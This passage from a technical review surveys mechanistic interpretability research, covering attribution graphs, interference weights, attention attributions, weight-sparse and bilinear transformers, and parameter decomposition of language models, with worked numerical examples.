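The swap is good evidence that the model's answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not explain why the answer changed to Sacramento. It doesn't test every edge in the graph. The interventions hold a range of layers at chosen values, so some changes in features within that range are guaranteed to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. In the examples in *Circuit Tracing*, the researchers also chose the range of layers with the largest effect and froze attention during the intervention, so edits could not redirect attention.

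Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same changes in the original and the substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement worsened over further layers. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain that nobody has tested by intervention.

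Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. On a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, including features that other features have suppressed. For example, when a question is about a person the model recognizes, features for known names suppress features that represent being unable to answer. To find the suppressed features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

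These tests come from the group that developed the method. Other researchers can now make graphs for popular open-weight models with a library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Weights between features that rarely meet

An attribution graph describes one prompt, while the fixed weights between transcoder features apply to every prompt. However, when Ameisen and colleagues read these weights for a feature that promotes the names of games, many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear relation to games.

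They attribute this to interference, which arises because features in superposition overlap, so that even unrelated ones have weights between them. In the simplest case, a network has to copy three features through two dimensions. It can place them at 120 degrees to each other, which gives these weights from each input feature to each output feature:

```
   1    -1/2   -1/2
 -1/2     1    -1/2
 -1/2   -1/2     1
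```

An ideal copying circuit would have zeros off the diagonal. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the outputs are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the copy is perfect. If the first two features are both active at 1, each comes out at ½ instead. This error does little harm if the two features rarely occur together.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a larger toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2 per cent of the time. If features fire independently, any two are active together on 0.04 per cent of inputs. Of the 10,000 weights between features, the ideal circuit needs only the 100 that connect each feature to itself. When they trained a second copy from a different starting point, those 100 weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the rest, the interference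 weights, were unrelated between copies.

In this model the interference weights are mostly small, so a reader could exclude most of them by ignoring small weights. That fails in a second toy model, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated circuit to imitate, because its real and interference weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues present these results as an informal note with low confidence, but they say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying one prompt at a time.

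One remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features fire together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the fixed weight V from source i to target j by a ratio of averages over a large body of text:

V × mean(a_i a_j) / mean(a_j)

Suppose the target is active on 10 tokens, at strength 2 each time. Source A has a fixed weight of 4 but is never active on those tokens, so its adjusted weight is 0. Source B has a fixed weight of 0.5 but is active at strength 3 on 8 of those tokens. Its ratio is (8 × 3 × 2) / (10 × 2) = 2.4, so its adjusted weight is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. When the researchers re-ranked the games feature's connections by adjusted weight, many more of them made sense.

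The adjusted weights depend on a particular collection of text, so they lose some of the independence from data that made fixed weights attractive. They also miss inhibition. If source A had a weight of −4 and reliably kept the target inactive, the two would never be active together, and A would again score 0. Ameisen and colleagues found that some extremely small weights became strong after the adjustment, so the adjustment does more than remove interference.

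Fixed weights between features can be easier to interpret when the analysis is limited to one task. One study of two-digit addition kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems, and most of the fixed weights among them were interpretable. For instance, features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 excite features for a sum ending in 5.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measured how much of a trained one-layer model remains when interference weights are removed. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights. Deleting the 70 per cent with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, equivalent to lowering the typical probability of the right token by 1 per cent. Deleting 85 per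 cent raised it by under 0.1 nats, but left about 50 million weights, 17 times the original number of parameters. In a sample, nearly half of all weights improved predictions at least slightly on average. The paper concludes that removing interference will probably not be enough without a better choice of features. It also mentions another approach, sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, which are trained so that each feature connects to only a few earlier ones.

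### Explaining where a head attends

Attribution graphs also don't show how attention patterns form, because they hold those patterns fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could be considered a step back, since Elhage and colleagues had explained this kind of attention in a two-layer model.

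Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the gap with query-key attributions. If the residual streams at the two positions are each written as a sum of features, an attention score splits into one term for every pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are activations at the query and key positions, and vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3 and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

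Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, to find out which heads to examine. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended preferentially to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. In an earlier step, other heads had carried the information that "Aunt" came before "Sally", as previous-token heads would. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally" only in the key computation of the important heads, the model stopped repeating the name and offered generic aunt names instead.

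This is looser than the minimal induction head, which matches identical tokens, though Haiku seems to match identical tokens too. When the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features also interacted with features for the token after "Mary". The two interactions contributed separately to the same scores.

The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two fit together. Other heads attended to "banana" when the question said "red". The model did not clearly retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Changing the colour features that these heads used for their queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The eigenvalues of W_QK, which provide a check on the weights that doesn't depend on the learned features, tended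 to be positive for the first group of heads and negative for the second.

Query-key attributions explain a position's attention score, but the attention it receives also depends on the scores of competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms in the score at every position, but they have no automatic way to find which competing positions matter.

Kamath and colleagues also had to give up transcoders for these graphs, because two transcoder features several layers apart can be connected through too many chains of attention heads to examine separately. They instead used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one attention layer. Edges through MLP layers then depend on gradients again, so a connection measured on one prompt may not hold on another.

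## Transformers small or constrained enough to be read from their weights, 2023 to 2026

Attribution graphs make a large model easier to follow by holding its attention patterns fixed on one prompt. Other researchers have studied transformers that are easier to read because their task is tiny or training restricted their weights.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. The model had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and it learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized those pairs quickly but took around 10,000 passes through them to get the other pairs right, a delay that researchers call grokking.

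The learned algorithm represents numbers as points on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are.

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
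3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The last expression equals 1 when c is the right answer, because whole turns around the circle make no difference. But with k = 1 alone, the next number would score 0.998, almost as high. The model adds cosines at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbour about −2.

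This is not visible in the raw weights. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding matrix across the 113 inputs. Only six frequencies were significant in size, and the model used five of them significantly later on. The matrix from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm.

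These weights cover steps 1 and 3. For step 2, the researchers relied on activations, fitting a quadratic in sines and cosines of a single frequency to each neuron. The fit explained over 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Relying on activations is less of a compromise here than in a language model, because it is easy to run the model on all 12,769 inputs.

They then tested the account by ablation. Guessing at random would give a loss of about 4.7.

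| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Deleting the parts of the computation that the explanation leaves out slightly improved the model, while deleting the parts it includes made the model worse than guessing. None of the language-model circuits found by patching passed a test this clear. But the result doesn't cover every network that learns modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that later work found changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms.

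### From a reading to a guaranteed accuracy

Checking every input soon becomes impossible as tasks grow. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used readings of the weights to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation than an exhaustive check. They trained 151 attention-only transformers, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to measure the true accuracy and compare it with the proven minimum.

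In the QK circuit of these models, the attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by 1, almost regardless of the current number. Each number therefore gets about 3.4 times (e¹·²⁴) as much attention as the number just below it. The OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to.

A proof in this method consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken reading can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. In effect, the program ablates everything the reading leaves out, using the most damaging values possible.

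| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the paths through the model and check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the reading to avoid most of those checks | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than a proof that runs every input, and its guarantee is less than 5 percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to small errors with no visible structure. Suppose that, according to a reading of the weights, the right answer leads by 10 logits, and three leftover terms can each change the lead by up to 4. On real inputs these terms may mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to subtract 12 from the lead, so it can't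 guarantee the right answer.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations obtained by any other method. A short proof shows that the explanation is simple, and a tight bound shows that it is accurate. This test is much stricter than a faithfulness score, but it requires a formal definition of success, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers and much harder to give for continuing a story well.

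### MLP layers that multiply

Nanda and colleagues could read steps 1 and 3 from weights, but not the step that passes through the ReLU. Bilinear MLP layers avoid this obstacle by having no such nonlinearity. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives their formula as

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron is the product of two weighted sums of its inputs.

The "New York" neuron described earlier can't be split into separate paths because it uses a ReLU. A bilinear neuron can instead compute x₁x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the current token is "York" and x₂ is 1 if the previous token is "New". This product is 1 on "New York" and 0 on "near York" or "New Delhi". The neuron's weight for the pair is fixed at 1 for every text.

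The weights of a whole layer form a three-dimensional array, or third-order tensor, with one entry for every pair of inputs and every output. To reduce it to something readable, choose one output direction. The remaining weights form a symmetric matrix Q, and its eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on break the output into separate squares:

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

For the "New York" neuron this becomes

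x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

The difference of the squares is 1 − 0 = 1 when both words are present and ¼ − ¼ = 0 when only one is. If only a few eigenvalues λ are large, a reader has only a few directions to interpret.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report such structure in toy tasks, image classification and language modelling. They describe the layers' performance as competitive and propose them as a drop-in replacement for current activation functions. The decomposition is exact and requires no data, but it covers only the MLP layers. Attention patterns still depend on the text, and researchers still have to work out what the directions in later layers represent.

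### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the number of connections instead. They trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many channels. A post about the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, presents weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain.

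Each circuit is for one of 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. A pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep, balancing the task loss against the number of nodes, and freezes every other node at its average over the training data.

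At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code about equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes made the model much worse at the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. They write to two residual channels, a "quote detector" and a "quote type classifier".
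2. A later attention head computes its keys from the detector and its values from the classifier. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the type to the last position, where its sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

If the constant query gives the opening mark a score of 4 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0, the mark gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 10), or about 85%, of the attention.

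| | Double mark | Single mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 1 | 1 |
| Quote type | 1 | −1 |
| Attention to the mark | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Output of the head | 0.85 | −0.85 |

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without any data from the task. They are less hopeful about a second circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string and has channels with 100 edges. A circuit for counting nested brackets involves about 1,500 edges.

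The bracket circuit allowed a good test of the researchers' understanding. The model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one. It measures depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability.

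Weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, in both training and use. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense models.

As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose sharply. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. This shows that the two models' representations correspond at that point, though the dense model might still compute them differently.

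### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on short English stories and again usually found smaller circuits in the sparse models. He then used the pruning algorithm to look for a circuit that did an absurd task, predicting "is" after a phrase such as "when Leo ran" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for predicting "he" or "she". There was no reason for the model to have learned the absurd task, so the pruning must have assembled a circuit that the model didn't use.

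Circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In one task, the original head attended strongly to the name, while the pruned version attended equally to every token. The pruned version still worked because its remaining value channels were nearly inactive except at names. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned using only sentences whose names had opposite genders, where "choose the opposite of the second name" works equally well. Many pruning runs produced circuits that used this wrong rule and failed when both names had the same gender, although the original model chose correctly in 81 per cent of such cases.

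Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. He criticizes pruning rather than sparse training. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. The weights in a sparse model are easier to read, but choosing which ones belong to a circuit still depends on an ablation experiment.

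### An explanation for each weight

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did without tasks and circuits. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and tried to describe when each one matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at every position in a body of text.
2. Take the positions that account for 90 per cent of the total change, with up to eight tokens on each side.
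3. Ask a language model for 100 short Python functions that could pick out such positions. For one weight, the chosen function checks whether the token is "import" or "from".
4. Score each function by restoring the weight only where the function applies, and then only where it doesn't.

Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, so the function recovers 90 per cent of the effect. Restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0008, so those positions account for 20 per cent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all positions.

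A function chosen from 100 candidates might fit only the text it came from, so the researchers also scored it on text that the language model hadn't seen. For the strictest measure, they used ten such samples and required the average score to pass reliably.

| Model | Original text | New text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
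| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many weights that pass reliably. The four models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the functions, but the rates differed by up to 30 percentage points, so the percentages depend heavily on the method.

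Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, but this conclusion depends on counting zero weights as explained. If 99 per cent of the weights are zero and 15 per cent of the rest have explanations, over 99 per cent of all weights count as explained, even though 85 per cent of the nonzero weights are unexplained.

Some failures probably reflect the limits of the functions. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use the previous eight tokens. The approach can also add detail. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model appears to detect digits, but its nine nonzero input weights separately distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

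The researchers study weights, but both their explanations and their tests come from running the model on text. A weight described as mattering at "import" or "from" might do something else on text unlike the samples, just as a neuron named from its activations might. The researchers also stress that they explain when a weight matters, not what it computes. Working out what it computes would still require looking at its sign and the neurons it connects.

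### Giving the weights to a language model

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* comes close to testing the strictest standard of readability, though on convolutional networks instead of transformers. Claude Opus 5.5 received only the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, with no class names or tools, and had to describe the images and what each output meant.

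| Training images | Network's accuracy | Claude's description | Classes named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (vehicles and animals) | 82.4% | Correct | 10 of 10 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 97.8% | Pen strokes, but of digits | 0 of 10 |
| SAT-6 (satellite images) | 99.6% | Photos of animals | 0 of 6 |

The perfect score on CIFAR-10 is less impressive because the dataset is so famous. As a control, the study moved the vehicle classes to different outputs without changing what the network computes. Claude noticed that the outputs still formed two groups and found the vehicles' new positions, but it named the classes in their usual order, so all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. In another control, which scrambled the values within each array of weights, Claude's confidence that the images came from CIFAR-10 fell from 90 to 45 per cent, but it still gave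 the same answer.

Claude inferred some facts from the numbers. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates, and that the KMNIST images had no colour, although the prompt described the input as RGB. But it reported examining mainly the first and last layers, and the study found no evidence that it could trace a computation through the layers between them.

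Most of these results come from single runs, and perhaps no reader could follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Specially trained systems seem to do better when they can also run code. The same paper cites Weight Oracles, language models fine-tuned to read weights, which reportedly simulated small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Simulation shows that a system can use the weights to predict a network's outputs, as running the network would, but it doesn't require a description of the algorithm that a person could follow.

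## Splitting the weights of dense models into parts, 2022 to 2026

Most language models are dense, meaning nearly all their weights are nonzero, and nobody trained them to be readable. Researchers have tried to rewrite their weight matrices as sums of simpler parts that a person can name. The simplest part is a rank-one matrix, which reads its input along one direction and writes to its output along another.

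### What a matrix reads and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues labelled the matrices of shallow models with tokens by multiplying the weights from input to output. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) labelled weights at any depth by multiplying single weight vectors by the embedding matrix and listing the highest-scoring tokens. This skips the layers in between, so the lists are meaningful only if the middle layers use roughly the same directions as the token embeddings. As a test, they used a shared vocabulary to match the parameters of separately trained models.

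Millidge and Black (2022) chose which vectors to project by singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as

W = σ₁w₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂w₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each r is a direction that the matrix reads, w is the direction it writes in response, and σ is the strength of the connection. All the r's are at right angles to each other, and so are all the w's. For example:

```
|  3.0   4.0 |
| -0.8   0.6 |
```

The first and strongest pair reads r₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and writes w₁ = (1, 0) with strength 5. The second pair reads (−0.8, 0.6) and writes (0, 1) with strength 1. For the input (1, 1), the first pair reads 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and writes 5 × 1.4 = 7 to the first coordinate. The second pair reads −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 and writes −0.2 to the second coordinate, so the output is (7, −0.2). If r₁ were close to the embedding of "France" and w₁ raised the logit of "Paris", the first pair would look like a stored fact.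 Millidge and Black judged the pairs they found in GPT-2 by whether each pair's top tokens shared a theme, and in many pairs they did.

Elhelo and Geva (2024) started from a relation, such as country to capital, and counted how often a head's OV matrix turned the first word of a pair into the second. The scores agreed with what the heads wrote when the models ran. In a version of the method without a fixed list of relations, human judges found the automatic descriptions of most heads plausible.

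Lists of nearest tokens can miss combinations. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a vector for a red apple that matches only "apple" or only "red". They studied CLIP, which places images and captions in one shared space, so text can label what its image heads write. They decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of one version into 4,096 pairs, 64 for each of the 16 heads per layer. Their algorithm approximated each written direction by a weighted sum of a few phrases, favoring phrases related to each other. One direction came out as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", so it seems to represent pairs of things.

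Gentile and colleagues replaced the written directions in the last layer with these approximations, and CLIP's accuracy hardly changed. They also removed pairs whose phrases described backgrounds, then tested CLIP on photographs of birds outside their usual habitat. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent, while removing the same number of pairs at random lowered it to 45.1. A similar edit against violent and sexual content had much less effect, raising the share of unsafe text queries for which CLIP retrieved the matching safe image from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent.

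Even 50 phrases did not fully describe some directions, perhaps because those directions carry information that no phrase describes. The method produces its labels without images, but the evidence that the labels are right comes from running CLIP on images. It covers only what a head writes, leaving the query and key matrices for later work.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (January 2025), Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that methods that analyse only activations confuse the structure of the data with the structure of the model. Suppose a layer represents "red" along one axis and "square" along another, and later layers use the two separately. If most red things in the data are square, a sparse autoencoder can learn a single "red square" feature, so that one feature is active instead of two. That feature describes the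 data correctly, but the model has no mechanism specific to red squares.

Goodfire, the company where much of the later work took place, makes the more general point that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computation that produced them.

Researchers usually intervene on features as well as finding them in activations, but this only partly answers the argument. An intervention can confirm that a direction matters without showing that it is one of the model's own units. Lindsey and colleagues swapped "Texas" features for "California" features and changed the model's answer as predicted, so the model evidently uses those directions. But activating the "red square" feature would also change the toy model's output as expected, because later layers would respond to its red and square components separately.

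Transcoders have a related weakness, because their wider architecture can represent computations that the original can't. Methods that split the weights keep the original architecture, but they also depend on data.

### Parts that add up to the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes the full list of a network's weights θ as a sum of parts P₁ + P₂ + …, and training reduces three quantities:

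1. The squared difference between θ and the sum of the parts.
2. The change in output when the network runs with only the few parts that a gradient estimate rates as most important for the current input.
3. The complexity of those parts, measured by a penalty that approximates their rank (how many separate read-write pairs each one needs).

A toy network shows how parameter decomposition differs from singular value decomposition. The network compresses five rarely active inputs into two numbers, then restores all five. Its first matrix has only two rows, so singular value decomposition can return at most two pairs of vectors, and each pair may mix several inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that parameter decomposition returns five parts, one for each input. In another toy network, introduced by Braun and colleagues,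 parameter decomposition finds 100 parts for 100 input features.

The original method was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings for larger networks, according to Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Every part took up as much memory as the whole network. Their replacement uses rank-one parts of single matrices, and a second network that looks at the activations and predicts how important each part is on each input. The prediction g runs from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each part by

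m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A part with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully removed and fully present, and the output should stay the same regardless.

Allowing every combination of removals matters because effects can cancel. Suppose part A adds 3 to a logit and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so someone who removes all the apparently unnecessary parts at once would conclude that neither is needed. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 3, so both count as important under the stricter rule that allows every combination.

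### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a whole language model this way. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They found that random removals miss rare but very damaging combinations, so they added an optimizer that searches for the values of r that disrupt the output most. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and its loss has five terms:

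| Term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Remainder | Squared difference between a matrix and the sum of its parts |
| Random removal | Change in predictions when r is random |
| Adversarial removal | Change in predictions when r is chosen to do damage |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ, over all parts and positions |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n), where n is the part's own total of gᵖ over the batch |

The frequency term breaks up parts that do two unrelated jobs. For a part that is important at four positions, the term is 4 × log₂5 = 9.3. Splitting it into two parts, each important at two of those positions, lowers the total to 2 × 2 × log₂3 = 6.3. The importance term is 4 either way.

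The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, and on average 205 of them were important at any one position. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the parts reproduced the model's predictions. The last column below gives the share of its original training computation that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
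| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random partial removal of unimportant parts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Adversarial removal did much more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,277). So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts makes the model worse than guessing uniformly. The researchers want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because an unlimited search could exploit harmless interference by removing only the parts whose small errors happen to cancel those of other parts.

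Many of the parts have recognizable roles. In the second layer, one query part and one key part are important on nearly every token and together direct attention to recent tokens. The pair acts across several heads, so a previous-token head is not always the right unit for describing this behaviour. The interaction computed from the weights is strongest at short distances, after a correction that uses data to find the sign of each part's typical activation. Ablating the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query parts changed the average attention very little.

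### Six parts or 150

For the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". In one of two searches for the parts behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues only required the selected parts to predict "her" with the rest removed. Six parts were enough, and with only those parts the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895. One route through them carried gender information from "princess", and the other used the verb "lost" to predict an object pronoun.

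The six parts are easy to read and can produce the answer, but the circuit is incomplete because it leaves out the parts that suppress other predictions. When the optimizer could choose which of the remaining parts to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Selecting parts to withstand such choices gave a graph of 150 parts, and even then the probability could drop to 0.443. The researchers suspect that much of the earlier work on finding circuits has the same problem, since it usually tests a circuit with everything else removed in one fixed way.

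The edges in these graphs are gradient attributions for one prompt, so they can miss effects through saturated attention. They also don't specify how one part's output depends on another's, so the graph alone isn't enough to calculate the model's output.

Editing one part by hand tested it more directly. The researchers took a part that reads the first character of an emoticon and changed its output so that the model would continue with "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. A small trained adjustment to the same matrix had smaller side effects on both measures when trained on 947 examples. When trained on only 10, it caused less disturbance than the hand edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers chose this task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

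### How the data select the parts

Each part is a fixed piece of the weights, but the weights alone don't determine which pieces to choose. For example, a two-by-two identity matrix can be split along its two axes or along its two diagonals, and the parts sum to the same matrix either way. Splitting along the axes requires only one part per input if every input lies on an axis, but splitting along the diagonals is better if every input lies on a diagonal.

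Vigouroux and Sharkey found a case of this in the five-input toy network, which passes its two compressed numbers through an identity matrix. Parameter decomposition on all the inputs returns two parts of that matrix, both always active. When they decomposed the network for one input, they recovered one part, covering only the direction that input uses. With three inputs, they recovered the whole matrix again.

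The evidence that a part is important also depends on data, because it comes from removing the part while the model runs on text. A trained network predicts which parts can be removed safely. In VPD, that network has eight layers and, judging by its published dimensions, roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. Researchers can inspect the finished parts without this network, but the claim that 205 of them matter at a typical position relies on its predictions. Different random starting points also gave different parts. The best matches between two full decompositions had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5, though some disagreement is harmless when several splits add up to the same operation.

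### Decomposing the weights for one task

In Vigouroux and Sharkey's method, the researcher explicitly chooses some target text, and the method looks for parts only for the computations used on that text. One large remainder per matrix holds everything else. On the target text, the optimizer can remove the remainder, so the small parts must perform the computations without it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in place, which discourages the parts from interfering with anything outside the target.

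For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, this took about 7 per cent of the computation needed to fully decompose the same four-layer model, and returned 1,638 parts. A model made only from these parts behaved similarly to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but its predictions were much worse on English and other programming languages, where the divergence was at least 2.

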